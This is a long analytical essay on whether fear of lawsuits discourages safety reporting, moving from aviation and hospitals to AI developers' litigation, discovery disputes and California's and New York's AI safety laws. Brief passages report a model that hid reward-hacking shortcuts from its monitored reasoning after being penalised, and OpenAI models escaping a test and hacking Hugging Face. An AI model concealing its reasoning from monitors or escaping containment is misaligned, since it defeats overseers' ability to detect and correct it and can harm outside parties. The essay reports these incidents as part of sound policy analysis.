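In 2001 a new Danish law promised air traffic controllers that their safety reports would stay confidential and that they would not be punished for honest mistakes they reported promptly. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Mistakes cannot have become 65 times more common in a year, so controllers must have left many unreported before the law.

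But the Danish law both removed the threat of punishment and closed the reports to journalists. Neither change had much to do with lawsuits, because Denmark has nothing like American discovery. The increase in reports is good evidence that fear suppresses reporting, but it does little to show that people fear lawsuits in particular.

American schemes also combine several protections, which makes their separate effects hard to measure.

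| Scheme | Protection in lawsuits | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act | A privilege in state and federal courts | Covers the act of reporting, not the error |
| NASA's reporting programme | NASA removes the names | The FAA waives most penalties for inadvertent violations |
| Airlines' own programmes | Courts disagree | The FAA and the airline normally agree not to punish accepted reports |
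| Danish law of 2001 | Little need for it | Covers honest mistakes reported promptly |

A dispute at American Airlines helps to separate the fear of lawsuits from the fear of company discipline. The airline's reporting programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 because the company and the pilots' union disagreed over protection from discipline. Lawsuits were not the subject of the dispute, although the Kentucky court gave pilots a new reason to worry about them that same year by opening Comair's reports to plaintiffs.

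Evidence from hospitals also suggests that lawsuits explain only a small part of under-reporting. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz 2013) cites evidence that doctors report too few errors even in specialties where patients seldom sue, and that doctors in New Zealand, where a no-fault scheme compensates injured patients, under-report almost as much as American ones. It also cites a 2003 survey of the fifty states that found little difference in under-reporting between confidential and non-confidential reporting systems. Each comparison has weaknesses (for example, states might adopt confidentiality because their hospitals report badly), but together they make it hard to attribute most under-reporting to lawsuits.

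In 2012, federal inspectors found that hospitals' reporting systems had picked up only about 14% of the harm done to a sample of Medicare patients in 2008. The main reason was that staff had not recognised roughly three-fifths of all the harmful events as something they should report, which protecting reports from lawsuits cannot fix.

The Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns against limits on lawsuits, quotes two law professors, David Hyman and Charles Silver, who found that doctors historically told patients little about errors even when the risk of being sued was low. They blame a culture of perfectionism that shames people who make mistakes. But their history covers only what doctors told patients, and doctors who didn't tell a patient about an error may still have told a colleague.

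According to another federal survey, more than half of American general hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation by 2019, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But their approval does not show that nurses and doctors report more errors because of the privilege.

### What hospitals learn from being sued

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, wanted to know whether fear of malpractice suits kept hospitals from discussing their errors. For the 2013 study she interviewed 25 people, nearly all of whom worked in risk management or patient safety at 15 hospitals and hospital groups. She found them through contacts at UCLA's hospital and then through their recommendations. In 2012 a national association of risk managers emailed her survey to its 5,251 members, and 413 of them, about 8%, sent usable replies. She then interviewed ten respondents, chosen to cover kinds of hospital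 that the first interviews had mostly missed.

The interviewees agreed that hospitals used to be secretive. One risk manager recalled that in 2000 the advice after a mistake was "Don't talk to anyone," and said the advice was now the opposite. Of the 293 respondents who answered a question about apologies, 81% worked at a hospital whose policy was to apologise when it concluded that its care had been unreasonable.

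Responses to that question also made it possible to test whether hospitals are more likely to have an apology policy when the law protects apologies. Most states prevent patients from using an apology as evidence of fault, though many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy. Among hospitals in states with such a law, 84% had an apology policy, compared with 80% elsewhere, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 35 hospitals were in states without protection, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also measured hospitals' policies rather than what doctors say to patients.

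Managers at the University of Michigan's hospitals saw legal discovery as a reason to be open with patients rather than secretive. They reasoned that the truth would come out in discovery eventually, so they might as well tell patients early and offer compensation. The number of claims fell from 136 in 1999 to 61 in 2006, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. Claims were also declining elsewhere, so openness may not fully explain the improvement, but it clearly did not cause the large increase in lawsuits that some researchers had predicted.

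Hospitals also used lawsuits to learn about incidents that staff had never reported and details that internal investigators had missed. In the survey, 86% of respondents often or sometimes studied new complaints for safety lessons, and 81% did the same with testimony and documents from discovery. In the best-known example, American anaesthetists began studying old malpractice files in 1983. About ten years later, their error rate had fallen to one in 200,000 uses of anaesthesia, from one in every 10,000 to 20,000. Better monitoring equipment spread through operating theatres during the same period, so studying the files can explain only part of the improvement.

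In *Introspection Through Litigation*, Schwartz (2015) compared hospitals with police departments, using her 2010 study of 26 law enforcement agencies. Those agencies rarely collected information about the lawsuits against them. In Portland, the city attorney's office refused to give the police auditor the claims he needed, and he took three years to find another city agency that would.

Schwartz suggests several reasons for the contrast. Most hospitals insure themselves and so pay for their own mistakes, while many cities pay for police misconduct from general funds. Hospitals employ risk managers, but a 2004 survey found that only 14 of 354 larger police agencies had them. Hospitals also have much stronger legal protection for their internal discussions. Plaintiffs routinely get access to police misconduct investigations, and some departments suspend these investigations once someone sues.

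### Were hospitals open because the law protected them?

This last difference leads to the main problem with Schwartz's conclusion that malpractice suits are not significantly reducing openness in hospitals. Every state protects at least some of hospitals' internal reviews of errors, and the 2005 Act adds a federal privilege. People at the hospitals she studied may have spoken freely because plaintiffs could not obtain what they said. If so, her study is evidence that these protections work, but it offers little evidence of how open hospitals would be without them.

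Several of her own interviews support that reading. South Carolina law protected doctors' reviews of other doctors but not nurses' reviews of other nurses. A small hospital there did not conduct nurses' reviews, although its risk manager thought they could be very useful. Another hospital asked staff to put extra comments about an incident on a separate sheet that plaintiffs could not obtain. Two hospitals had avoided detailed discussion of open lawsuits until they gained federal protection as patient safety organisations. The risk manager at one of them said discussions had since become "more transparent," whereas the hospital used to share such information only on a "need-to-know basis."

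The South Carolina example is about as direct as this kind of evidence gets, since the hospital handled two similar reviews differently because the law treated them differently. But it is one person's account of one hospital. Schwartz reports all of these cases and names evidentiary protection as one cause of the new openness within hospitals, so her argument is more qualified than her headline conclusion.

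The survey has other limits, most of which Schwartz acknowledges. People chose whether to answer, and those who refused may have been more inclined to see lawsuits as harmful. Hospitals with more than 400 beds made up 41% of the sample but 9% of registered hospitals. Risk managers were also describing their own work and had reason to describe it favourably. Most importantly, they are not the people who decide whether to report a mistake in the first place. In another survey she cites, 96% of doctors agreed that they had a duty to speak up about a colleague who was unfit to practise, yet 45% had kept quiet about one.

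Hospitals may learn from lawsuits even if the fear of being sued also discourages staff from reporting problems. A hospital that first hears about an injury from a plaintiff's lawyer might have heard sooner from a nurse who was not afraid of being sued. Schwartz's evidence is strongest against the idea that lawsuits do nothing for safety. Abolishing lawsuits would remove a source of information that hospitals evidently use, so the case for protecting internal reports is better than the case for blocking lawsuits.

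### The self-critical analysis privilege

In 1970, long before Congress passed the 2005 Act, a federal judge in Washington tried to create a similar protection. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, a malpractice case over a patient's death, the plaintiff asked for the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed the treatment. The court refused, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another constructively in "an atmosphere of apprehension" about lawsuits, and that the public benefited from their candour. It cited no study of how doctors behaved in such meetings.

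Companies soon asked for the same protection for other internal reviews, such as audits of discrimination in hiring. Some courts agreed in the 1970s, and the protection became known as the self-critical analysis privilege. It typically covered a candid review that a company had kept confidential, if the public had a strong interest in such reviews and disclosure would discourage them.

Most federal courts later refused to apply it or declined to say whether it existed. The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar claim in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* in 1990. The university wanted to withhold the confidential assessments it used in tenure decisions, arguing that reviewers would otherwise stop being honest. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but said others might back up their opinions with specific examples. People who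 argue that the risk of disclosure leads to thinner records usually leave out the possibility that it could also improve them.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court in California ordered a company to give an injured seaman the minutes of meetings at which the crew had discussed hazards on the ship. The court thought that even without legal protection, companies had plenty of reasons to hold such meetings, including the wish to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. The interviews about data breaches later supported this view, at least for routine security tests. Dana Ortiz's battery test at Larkfield was also a routine review, so under this ruling her memo would not be protected either. The court did not decide whether reviews held after an accident might deserve more protection.

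Judges have been inconsistent about how much evidence they require for the argument that people will speak less candidly without legal protection. The Supreme Court accepted it without data in *Upjohn*, a case about attorney-client privilege. In 1996 the Court accepted, on little more than professional opinion and common sense, that patients would stop confiding in psychotherapists unless their conversations were privileged. But attorney-client privilege was already centuries old, and by 1996 every state had some form of privilege for psychotherapists. A company that wants a new privilege for its safety reviews has neither a long tradition nor widespread legislation to support it, so the lack of evidence counts against it more heavily.

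The appeals court that decided Loux's case had refused to create a privilege in 2007, when a doctor suing for discrimination wanted a hospital's reviews of other doctors. It said that new privileges "should not be lightly created." In 2024 it enforced the 2005 Act for BayCare in a very similar dispute. Brasher explained that Congress had written this privilege, so the judges had to apply it whether or not they thought it did any good.

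## AI developers: what their records and lawsuits show so far

Congress has not given AI developers a privilege like the hospitals', and they already face many lawsuits. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, unofficially counts about 80 suits against OpenAI by states or by people claiming injury, and another 29 over copyright.

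AI developers may also find it harder than social media companies did to end a case before discovery. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields websites from liability for what their users post, and Stanford Law School notes that technology companies typically invoke it before discovery begins. Olson reports that legal experts think Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot writes them itself. If those experts are right, AI developers have had a strong reason to worry about their internal documents from the start.

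There is little evidence so far about whether worry about lawsuits has changed what AI developers' employees write. Much of it comes from disputes over pirated books, which show how judges treat the developers' messages and deletions but don't concern safety.

### OpenAI's deleted books

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, an illegal online library. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, trained its GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 language models on them, and deleted both datasets in mid-2022. Authors who later sued for copyright infringement want to know why OpenAI deleted them. If the reasons show that OpenAI knew it was breaking the law, a court could award up to $150,000 for each book. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026) traces how OpenAI's explanation for the deletion changed.

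| Date | What OpenAI told the authors or the court |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | It deleted the datasets "due to their non-use" |
| January 2025 | An in-house lawyer testified that the decision involved lawyers, and OpenAI claimed privilege over the rest |
| May 2025 | It would not stop the authors from asking about non-use |
| June 2025 | It tried to replace its 2024 letters with versions that left out non-use |
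| July 2025 | It did not believe that any of the reasons fell outside privilege |

In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. She thought the messages would probably help show whether OpenAI had infringed knowingly, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She held that OpenAI had waived attorney-client privilege by disclosing one reason for the deletion and then repeatedly changing its position. She also thought that by denying wilful infringement, OpenAI was in effect claiming good faith, which made its lawyers' advice relevant.

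At a hearing in January, Judge Sidney Stein told OpenAI that its wavering was "not a good look," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on 6 February he set Wang's order aside. He reasoned that the words "due to non-use" reveal no legal advice, so OpenAI did not waive privilege by using them. He considered its later statements "inartful" but not bad enough to forfeit the privilege. He also held that a company can deny wilfulness without claiming it believed it was acting lawfully.

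To keep the messages secret, OpenAI promised not to argue at trial that it had believed its conduct was legal. If that defence succeeds, a court can limit damages to $200 per infringement. A developer that sends its safety research through lawyers could face a similar choice. It could withhold a risk assessment as privileged or show it to the jury as evidence of care, but it generally could not do both.

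The deletion is weak evidence of a chilling effect. OpenAI has claimed that every reason for it was privileged, which implies that legal advice played a large part in the decision, but the advice could have been either to get rid of evidence or to stop keeping pirated books. OpenAI later recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say they are incomplete. The datasets were training material, so their loss did not erase anyone's study of a risk.

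### Legal advice after the fact

The authors had also argued that the crime-fraud exception removed the privilege. Wang and Stein both rejected this, because OpenAI's discussions about deleting the books must have come after the alleged crime of downloading them. Wang also did not accept that the "substantial legal uncertainty" OpenAI faced at the time was enough to make the deletion spoliation.

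Meta had won on the same point two months before Wang's order. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, authors accused Meta of sharing more than 40 terabytes of pirated material while it downloaded books for AI training. They wanted to see the redacted parts of an internal document dated 27 June 2024. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ruled that the lawyers' comments in those parts could not have furthered the downloading, because by the authors' own account it had finished by then.

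This reasoning may give less protection to legal advice about safety. A download ends, but a developer keeps selling a chatbot while its lawyers advise on it. A plaintiff who accuses the company of misleading customers about safety could argue that the deception was continuing when the lawyers gave their advice. Judge Williams accepted a similar argument about timing when she ruled on the lawyers' advice to Meta's researchers.

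Hixson also considered a label much like Google's. A Meta employee who was not a lawyer had set an entry's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW," and Meta had redacted what came next. Hixson ordered Meta to reveal the redacted text because the employee was only following a company policy and had neither asked for nor received legal advice.

OpenAI lost a larger dispute of this kind on 1 October 2025, when Wang rejected its confidentiality claims over most of a disputed set of emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that they covered OpenAI's training process, the deletion of the Library Genesis material and plans to collect more books. OpenAI's staff had evidently discussed a legally awkward subject in ordinary workplace chat. This is evidence against the idea that AI developers were already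 careful about what they wrote when these disputes began, though such orders could make them more careful.

Documents from one AI lawsuit also turn up in others. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a journal that came to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the journal to the copyright plaintiffs too (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). Two months later, she ordered OpenAI to give them the sworn testimony of Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive from Musk's case (MLex, *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*, 2026). With dozens of injury suits pending, an engineer's warning about ChatGPT could be used repeatedly, as Edward Ivey's memo was against General Motors.

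### Disappearing messages at xAI

The most direct staff account of an AI developer avoiding record-keeping comes from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked at Elon Musk's AI company from April to July 2025. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over their deal to build ChatGPT into Apple's devices. OpenAI (2026) responded with a court filing that relies on the former officer's sworn statement to accuse xAI of systematically destroying evidence.

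He says that disappearing messages were "the default way to communicate within the company." He and Musk discussed business only on Signal and XChat, two encrypted messaging apps, and Musk set their messages to delete themselves within a week. Executives made messages disappear sooner when the information was more sensitive. In his 25-year career, he had never worked anywhere that used email so little. He recalls no instruction to preserve anything, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

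When OpenAI asked xAI to admit that its executives had sent relevant messages this way, xAI denied it on the basis that it was not currently aware of any. OpenAI answered that nobody can be aware of messages that no longer exist.

The former executive saw these practices himself and gave a sworn account of them, but he now works for OpenAI, which benefits from that account. He is also less clear about motive than OpenAI's lawyers. He believes Musk wanted "to ensure that communications were not preserved," which could reflect a fear of leaks as easily as a fear of lawsuits. The lawyers say the aim was to deprive opponents in litigation of evidence. They have an interest in saying so because Rule 37(e) allows its harshest penalties only for that intent.

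The messages he describes were about strategy, finances and how xAI's chatbot, Grok, compared with its rivals. He does not mention safety research, but he says employees at all levels used Signal, and an app set to delete messages would also delete an engineer's warning about Grok. xAI's use of Signal is therefore the closest parallel to Google's chats, though the evidence for it is weaker.

According to press reports at the time, employees left OpenAI in 2025 over its economic research, complaining that the company had grown reluctant to publish findings that made AI look bad for the economy. This suggests a concern about reputation rather than lawsuits, because a study predicting job losses would embarrass OpenAI, but few people could sue over it. Reluctance to publish also does not prove that nobody did the research or wrote it down.

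### What the injury suits have revealed

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers by not disclosing risks it knew about (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

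To prove that OpenAI knew, the states will want its test results, incident reports and internal warnings. The states filed too recently for discovery to have revealed much, and the injury suits have mostly had to use material that was already public. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that Altman overruled OpenAI's safety team and squeezed months of testing of GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, into one week. It quotes a senior researcher's public post on leaving the company, which warned that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." It also uses a quotation that had appeared in the press, about OpenAI planning the launch party before it knew the test results.

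Carrier's lawyers criticise OpenAI for testing too little. A developer cannot avoid that accusation by running fewer tests, just as the carmaker in Viscusi's experiment did not escape punishment by doing no analysis.

Another suit shows how plaintiffs can use a safety measure against the company that built it. The plaintiff, known as Jane Doe, says she warned OpenAI about a user who was harassing her with reports written by ChatGPT, and that the company called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. Her lawyers learned that OpenAI has an internal flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons," and argue that the flag's existence strongly suggests such content is widespread on ChatGPT. This inference is poor, because a company might sensibly watch for a danger that is rare but catastrophic. But a developer that expects plaintiffs to argue this way has a reason not to build the flag,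 or at least to give it a vaguer name.

A day after filing suit, Jane Doe asked for expedited discovery from OpenAI (*Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*, 2026). Her request suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers expect the company's own records to matter.

Meta provides the clearest example of an AI developer's safety tests becoming evidence. Damon McCoy, a professor who testified as an expert for New Mexico in its suit over children's safety, cited Meta's internal tests of its chatbots. In the worst result, the chatbots broke Meta's own content rules 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta ran these tests and kept the results, although a cautious general counsel would rather not have such a figure on record.

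Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* recounts that in August 2025 Reuters obtained a leaked internal Meta policy that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. A senator then demanded documents from Meta, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to it and other technology companies. If Meta has since become more guarded about writing chatbot rules, it will be hard to separate the effect of the leak from that of the lawsuits, as it was after Frances Haugen's disclosures.

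### Warnings after the Meta verdicts

When juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in March 2026, some commentators predicted that technology companies would stop examining their products. One was Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt and has long defended Section 230. In his Techdirt article *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, he noted that some of the most damaging evidence came from employees who had raised concerns about safety. He concluded that "the rational corporate response is to stop putting anything in writing" and that general counsels were learning that "ignorance is safer than inquiry."

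He named no company that had done this, and he was writing the day after the second verdict. He also assumed that a company can only lose by examining a risk, but Larkfield could end up better off by recording its battery test.

Lawyers who advise companies disagreed that companies should examine the safety of their products less. Amy Mushahwar, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026), expected companies to reassess the safety of their platforms, "making sure they understand the platform." In Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026), Justin Daniels, a lawyer, and Jodi Daniels, a privacy consultant, recommended studying worst cases from the first stage of design. They thought this advice applied especially to AI, because a developer cannot easily blame its users for what its model writes.

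But they also wanted lawyers involved from the start and warned that every internal debate over features meant to hold users' attention is now potential evidence. A company could follow this advice by doing more risk analysis and writing less of it down, as many did with data breaches once lawyers took charge.

No public evidence so far shows that an AI developer has cut back its research or records because of the verdicts. Such changes take years to become public, so it is too early to tell whether any have occurred. Congress received the researchers' fullest account of Meta's 2021 rules four years later, and a jury saw the complaints about its lawyers' slide edits after three years. If an AI developer adopted similar rules last spring, outsiders might not learn of them until about 2030.

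### Unfavourable results that developers publish

AI developers regularly publish problems with their models in the safety reports that accompany new models, which suggests that they are not generally afraid to record them. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) is one example.

Models like Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad behaviour. In one training run, Google accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts that appeared in this reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often but took more of them without mentioning them, so its reasoning became a worse guide to what it was doing.

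Nobody outside Google would have known about the mistake if the company had not reported it, and Google had trained its staff for years to write with lawsuits in mind. Its report is therefore good evidence against a general fear of recording AI risks. It is weaker evidence about the most sensitive risks, because Google chose what to include, could edit the report before publication, and used the episode to support its policy of not penalising a model's reasoning. Developers' safety reports are also not entirely voluntary, because the law now requires them to report some risks.

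The error would also have been of little use to a plaintiff, because it happened in training and Google did not connect it with an injury to anyone. In the trade-off that Larkfield faced, the record was immediately useful, because Google's engineers could avoid repeating the error, and it added almost nothing to the cost of a future lawsuit.

### Testing models and studying people

Most of the bad news in these reports comes from tests of a model's behaviour. Researchers give the model a task or a conversation and record whether it cheats, helps with a weapon or encourages self-harm. They can run thousands of tests in a day without involving any users, then retrain the model and run the tests again.

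A study of effects on users measures whether people become lonelier, more dependent or more deluded after months of using a chatbot. It needs human participants and a comparison group, and it takes much longer. It may also reveal a fault that the company cannot fix without making the product less engaging.

A behaviour test can show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous answers, but a plaintiff must still prove that the answers caused an injury, which is harder. An internal study linking heavy use to worse mental health would help prove this. The studies that caused Meta the most trouble were mostly studies of users, and its lawyers paid the most attention to them. If the risk of having to hand over research in lawsuits is discouraging AI developers from doing it, studies of users should therefore decline first, while behaviour tests continue to appear.

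OpenAI has published some research on its users. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week trial in which almost 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, although they may have used it more because they were lonely. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

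OpenAI published this alarming estimate while defending a suit over the same danger, which counts against the simplest version of the chilling effect. But OpenAI counted conversations and did not measure whether ChatGPT had made anyone better or worse. The trial did address people's well-being, but it came out before the Raine suit. A fairer test of how litigation affects research would be whether OpenAI repeats the trial now, with dozens of injury suits pending.

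Meta has been less forthcoming about its chatbots. Senator Markey's office published a letter complaining that Meta had ignored a question about the chatbots' potential social and emotional effects on younger users. Markey concluded that Meta was either hiding its research or not doing any. Another possibility is that Meta's lawyers advised against answering a senator's questions while the company was in court. That would also be legal caution, but it would affect only what Meta tells outsiders.

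The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) says that the evidence on how chatbots affect people is still developing and that independent researchers need more information. Fear of lawsuits could be one reason this information is lacking, but chatbots are also new, long-term studies take time, and companies have a commercial reason not to look for harm in popular products.

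### Chat logs as evidence

Chatbot transcripts record a product's behavior much more fully than any record a Ford Pinto produced. In the Raine case, the conversations became evidence. OpenAI says it filed the transcripts under seal and that the family chose to keep only part of them secret.

Plaintiffs can also ask for other people's conversations with a chatbot. The copyright plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs, and Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) called the dispute potentially the first significant test of whether companies must produce such records. OpenAI has since lost much of that dispute. In March 2026, after a fight over a sample of 20 million logs, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, with users' identities removed.

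These orders make it harder for developers to avoid damaging documents by the most drastic method, which is not doing the research. Users in effect test a chatbot every day, and the developer stores the results. If a judge made a similar order in an injury case, the plaintiffs' experts could search the logs and count how often the model had encouraged a delusion. They could not tell from the logs alone what happened to the users afterwards. A developer could respond by keeping logs for less time, but it would lose information that its own safety staff need.

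### What employees tell a chatbot

Employees also create records when they use chatbots at work. Someone who once would have thought through a problem alone or discussed it in person may now type it into a program that saves every word. In the Heppner case, which concerned a criminal defendant, Judge Jed Rakoff explained why conversations with a chatbot may not be privileged, although conversations with a lawyer about the same problem usually would be.

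Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was under investigation, he used Claude, the chatbot made by the AI developer Anthropic, to outline possible defences, and later shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave several reasons for letting prosecutors read them:

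- Claude is not a lawyer, and attorney-client privilege depends on a relationship with one.
- Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including regulators.
- He had not used Claude to get legal advice from it, and sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.
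- Work-product protection did not apply because he had acted on his own, and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed his lawyers' advice into Claude, he had given up the privilege over that advice as well. An engineer who pastes a company lawyer's comments on a safety study into a public chatbot could raise the question of whether the company has given up its privilege over those comments.

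Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that by its logic a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. Others have compared Claude to an online word processor, which people often use to draft confidential letters. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a federal court in Michigan took a different approach earlier in 2026 to the ChatGPT conversations of someone without a lawyer.

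The foundation also lists questions that Rakoff left open, including whether the result would change for a chatbot that is not open to the public. This matters to AI developers because their employees can use their own company's models. An Anthropic employee who consults Claude on an internal system gives nothing to an outside firm, so Rakoff's point about confidentiality would be much weaker, though Claude would still not be a lawyer.

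Rakoff did suggest a way around the problem. Claude might have counted as a lawyer's assistant if a lawyer had told Heppner to use it. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that Rakoff's reasoning also applies to some chatbots sold to businesses, and advises companies to have lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters. A company that followed this advice broadly could end up putting lawyers in charge of its engineers' conversations with AI tools, much as lawyers handling data breaches took charge of forensic investigators.

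Chatbots also make careful wording less useful as a precaution. Suppose Ortiz pastes the first draft of her memo into a chatbot, including the sentence about somebody's garage burning down, and asks for a version that will cause less trouble in a lawsuit. The memo she sends her manager gives the failure rate and leaves out the fire. But if Larkfield keeps the conversation, the homeowner's lawyers can ask for that too, and a jury would see both the original sentence and her reason for removing it.

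## Laws that require AI developers to record risks, and proposals to protect the records

Larkfield was free to skip its battery test and so leave no result for a plaintiff to find. The largest AI developers have had less of that freedom since 1 January 2026, when a California law began requiring them to publish how they assess certain extreme dangers and what they find. A similar New York law takes effect a year later, and a European law has applied since August 2025.

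### California's SB 53

The text of the law appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It covers "frontier developers," companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have most of the duties:

- They must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and respond to incidents.
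- With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority such as the police. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must justify the redactions and keep the redacted text for five years. The Act does not require them to keep drafts or chats.

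California's AI safety law does not prescribe any particular test. A developer chooses its own tests, and breaks the law if it then fails to follow its own safety framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control" dangers. If the group is right, OpenAI would have been legally safer if it had promised less.

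The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are subject to it. In one version of the Larkfield calculation, where managers had a 10% chance of acting on the memo, writing it left the company $2.9 million worse off. That company would lose less by paying a single $1 million fine than by writing the memo, even if the state were certain to detect the violation.

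An injured person who sues can use anything the developer has published. California's public-records law doesn't give plaintiffs access to the state's copies of incident reports or summaries of assessments about internal use, because SB 53 exempts them. But nothing in SB 53 prevents a plaintiff from demanding the developer's copies in discovery, along with the full assessments, and the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." As the National Law Review points out, the Act gives private plaintiffs no right to sue over violations, so they cannot use it to sue a developer for failing to file a report.

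Most people now suing AI developers would find little of use in the records SB 53 requires, which concern catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. SB 53 does not require a developer to find out whether its chatbot makes teenagers lonelier. Lawsuits seem more likely to discourage studies of users than other research, and SB 53 does not protect those studies.

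As passed in 2025, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets injured users sue and requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts would not show whether the chatbot had harmed anyone.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and the state senator who wrote the law, Scott Wiener, calls that omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions help to explain the gap. Losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater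 risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026).

California was able to demand documents from OpenAI without using SB 53. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, served a subpoena on the company in late September as part of an existing investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 15 November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A subpoena can reach internal messages that no reporting law would make a company submit, so a developer that kept its official reports bland could still have to hand over the messages behind them.

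### New York and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, late amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

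New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The short deadline gives lawyers less time to negotiate the wording, but first accounts are often wrong, as investigators of data breaches have found. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

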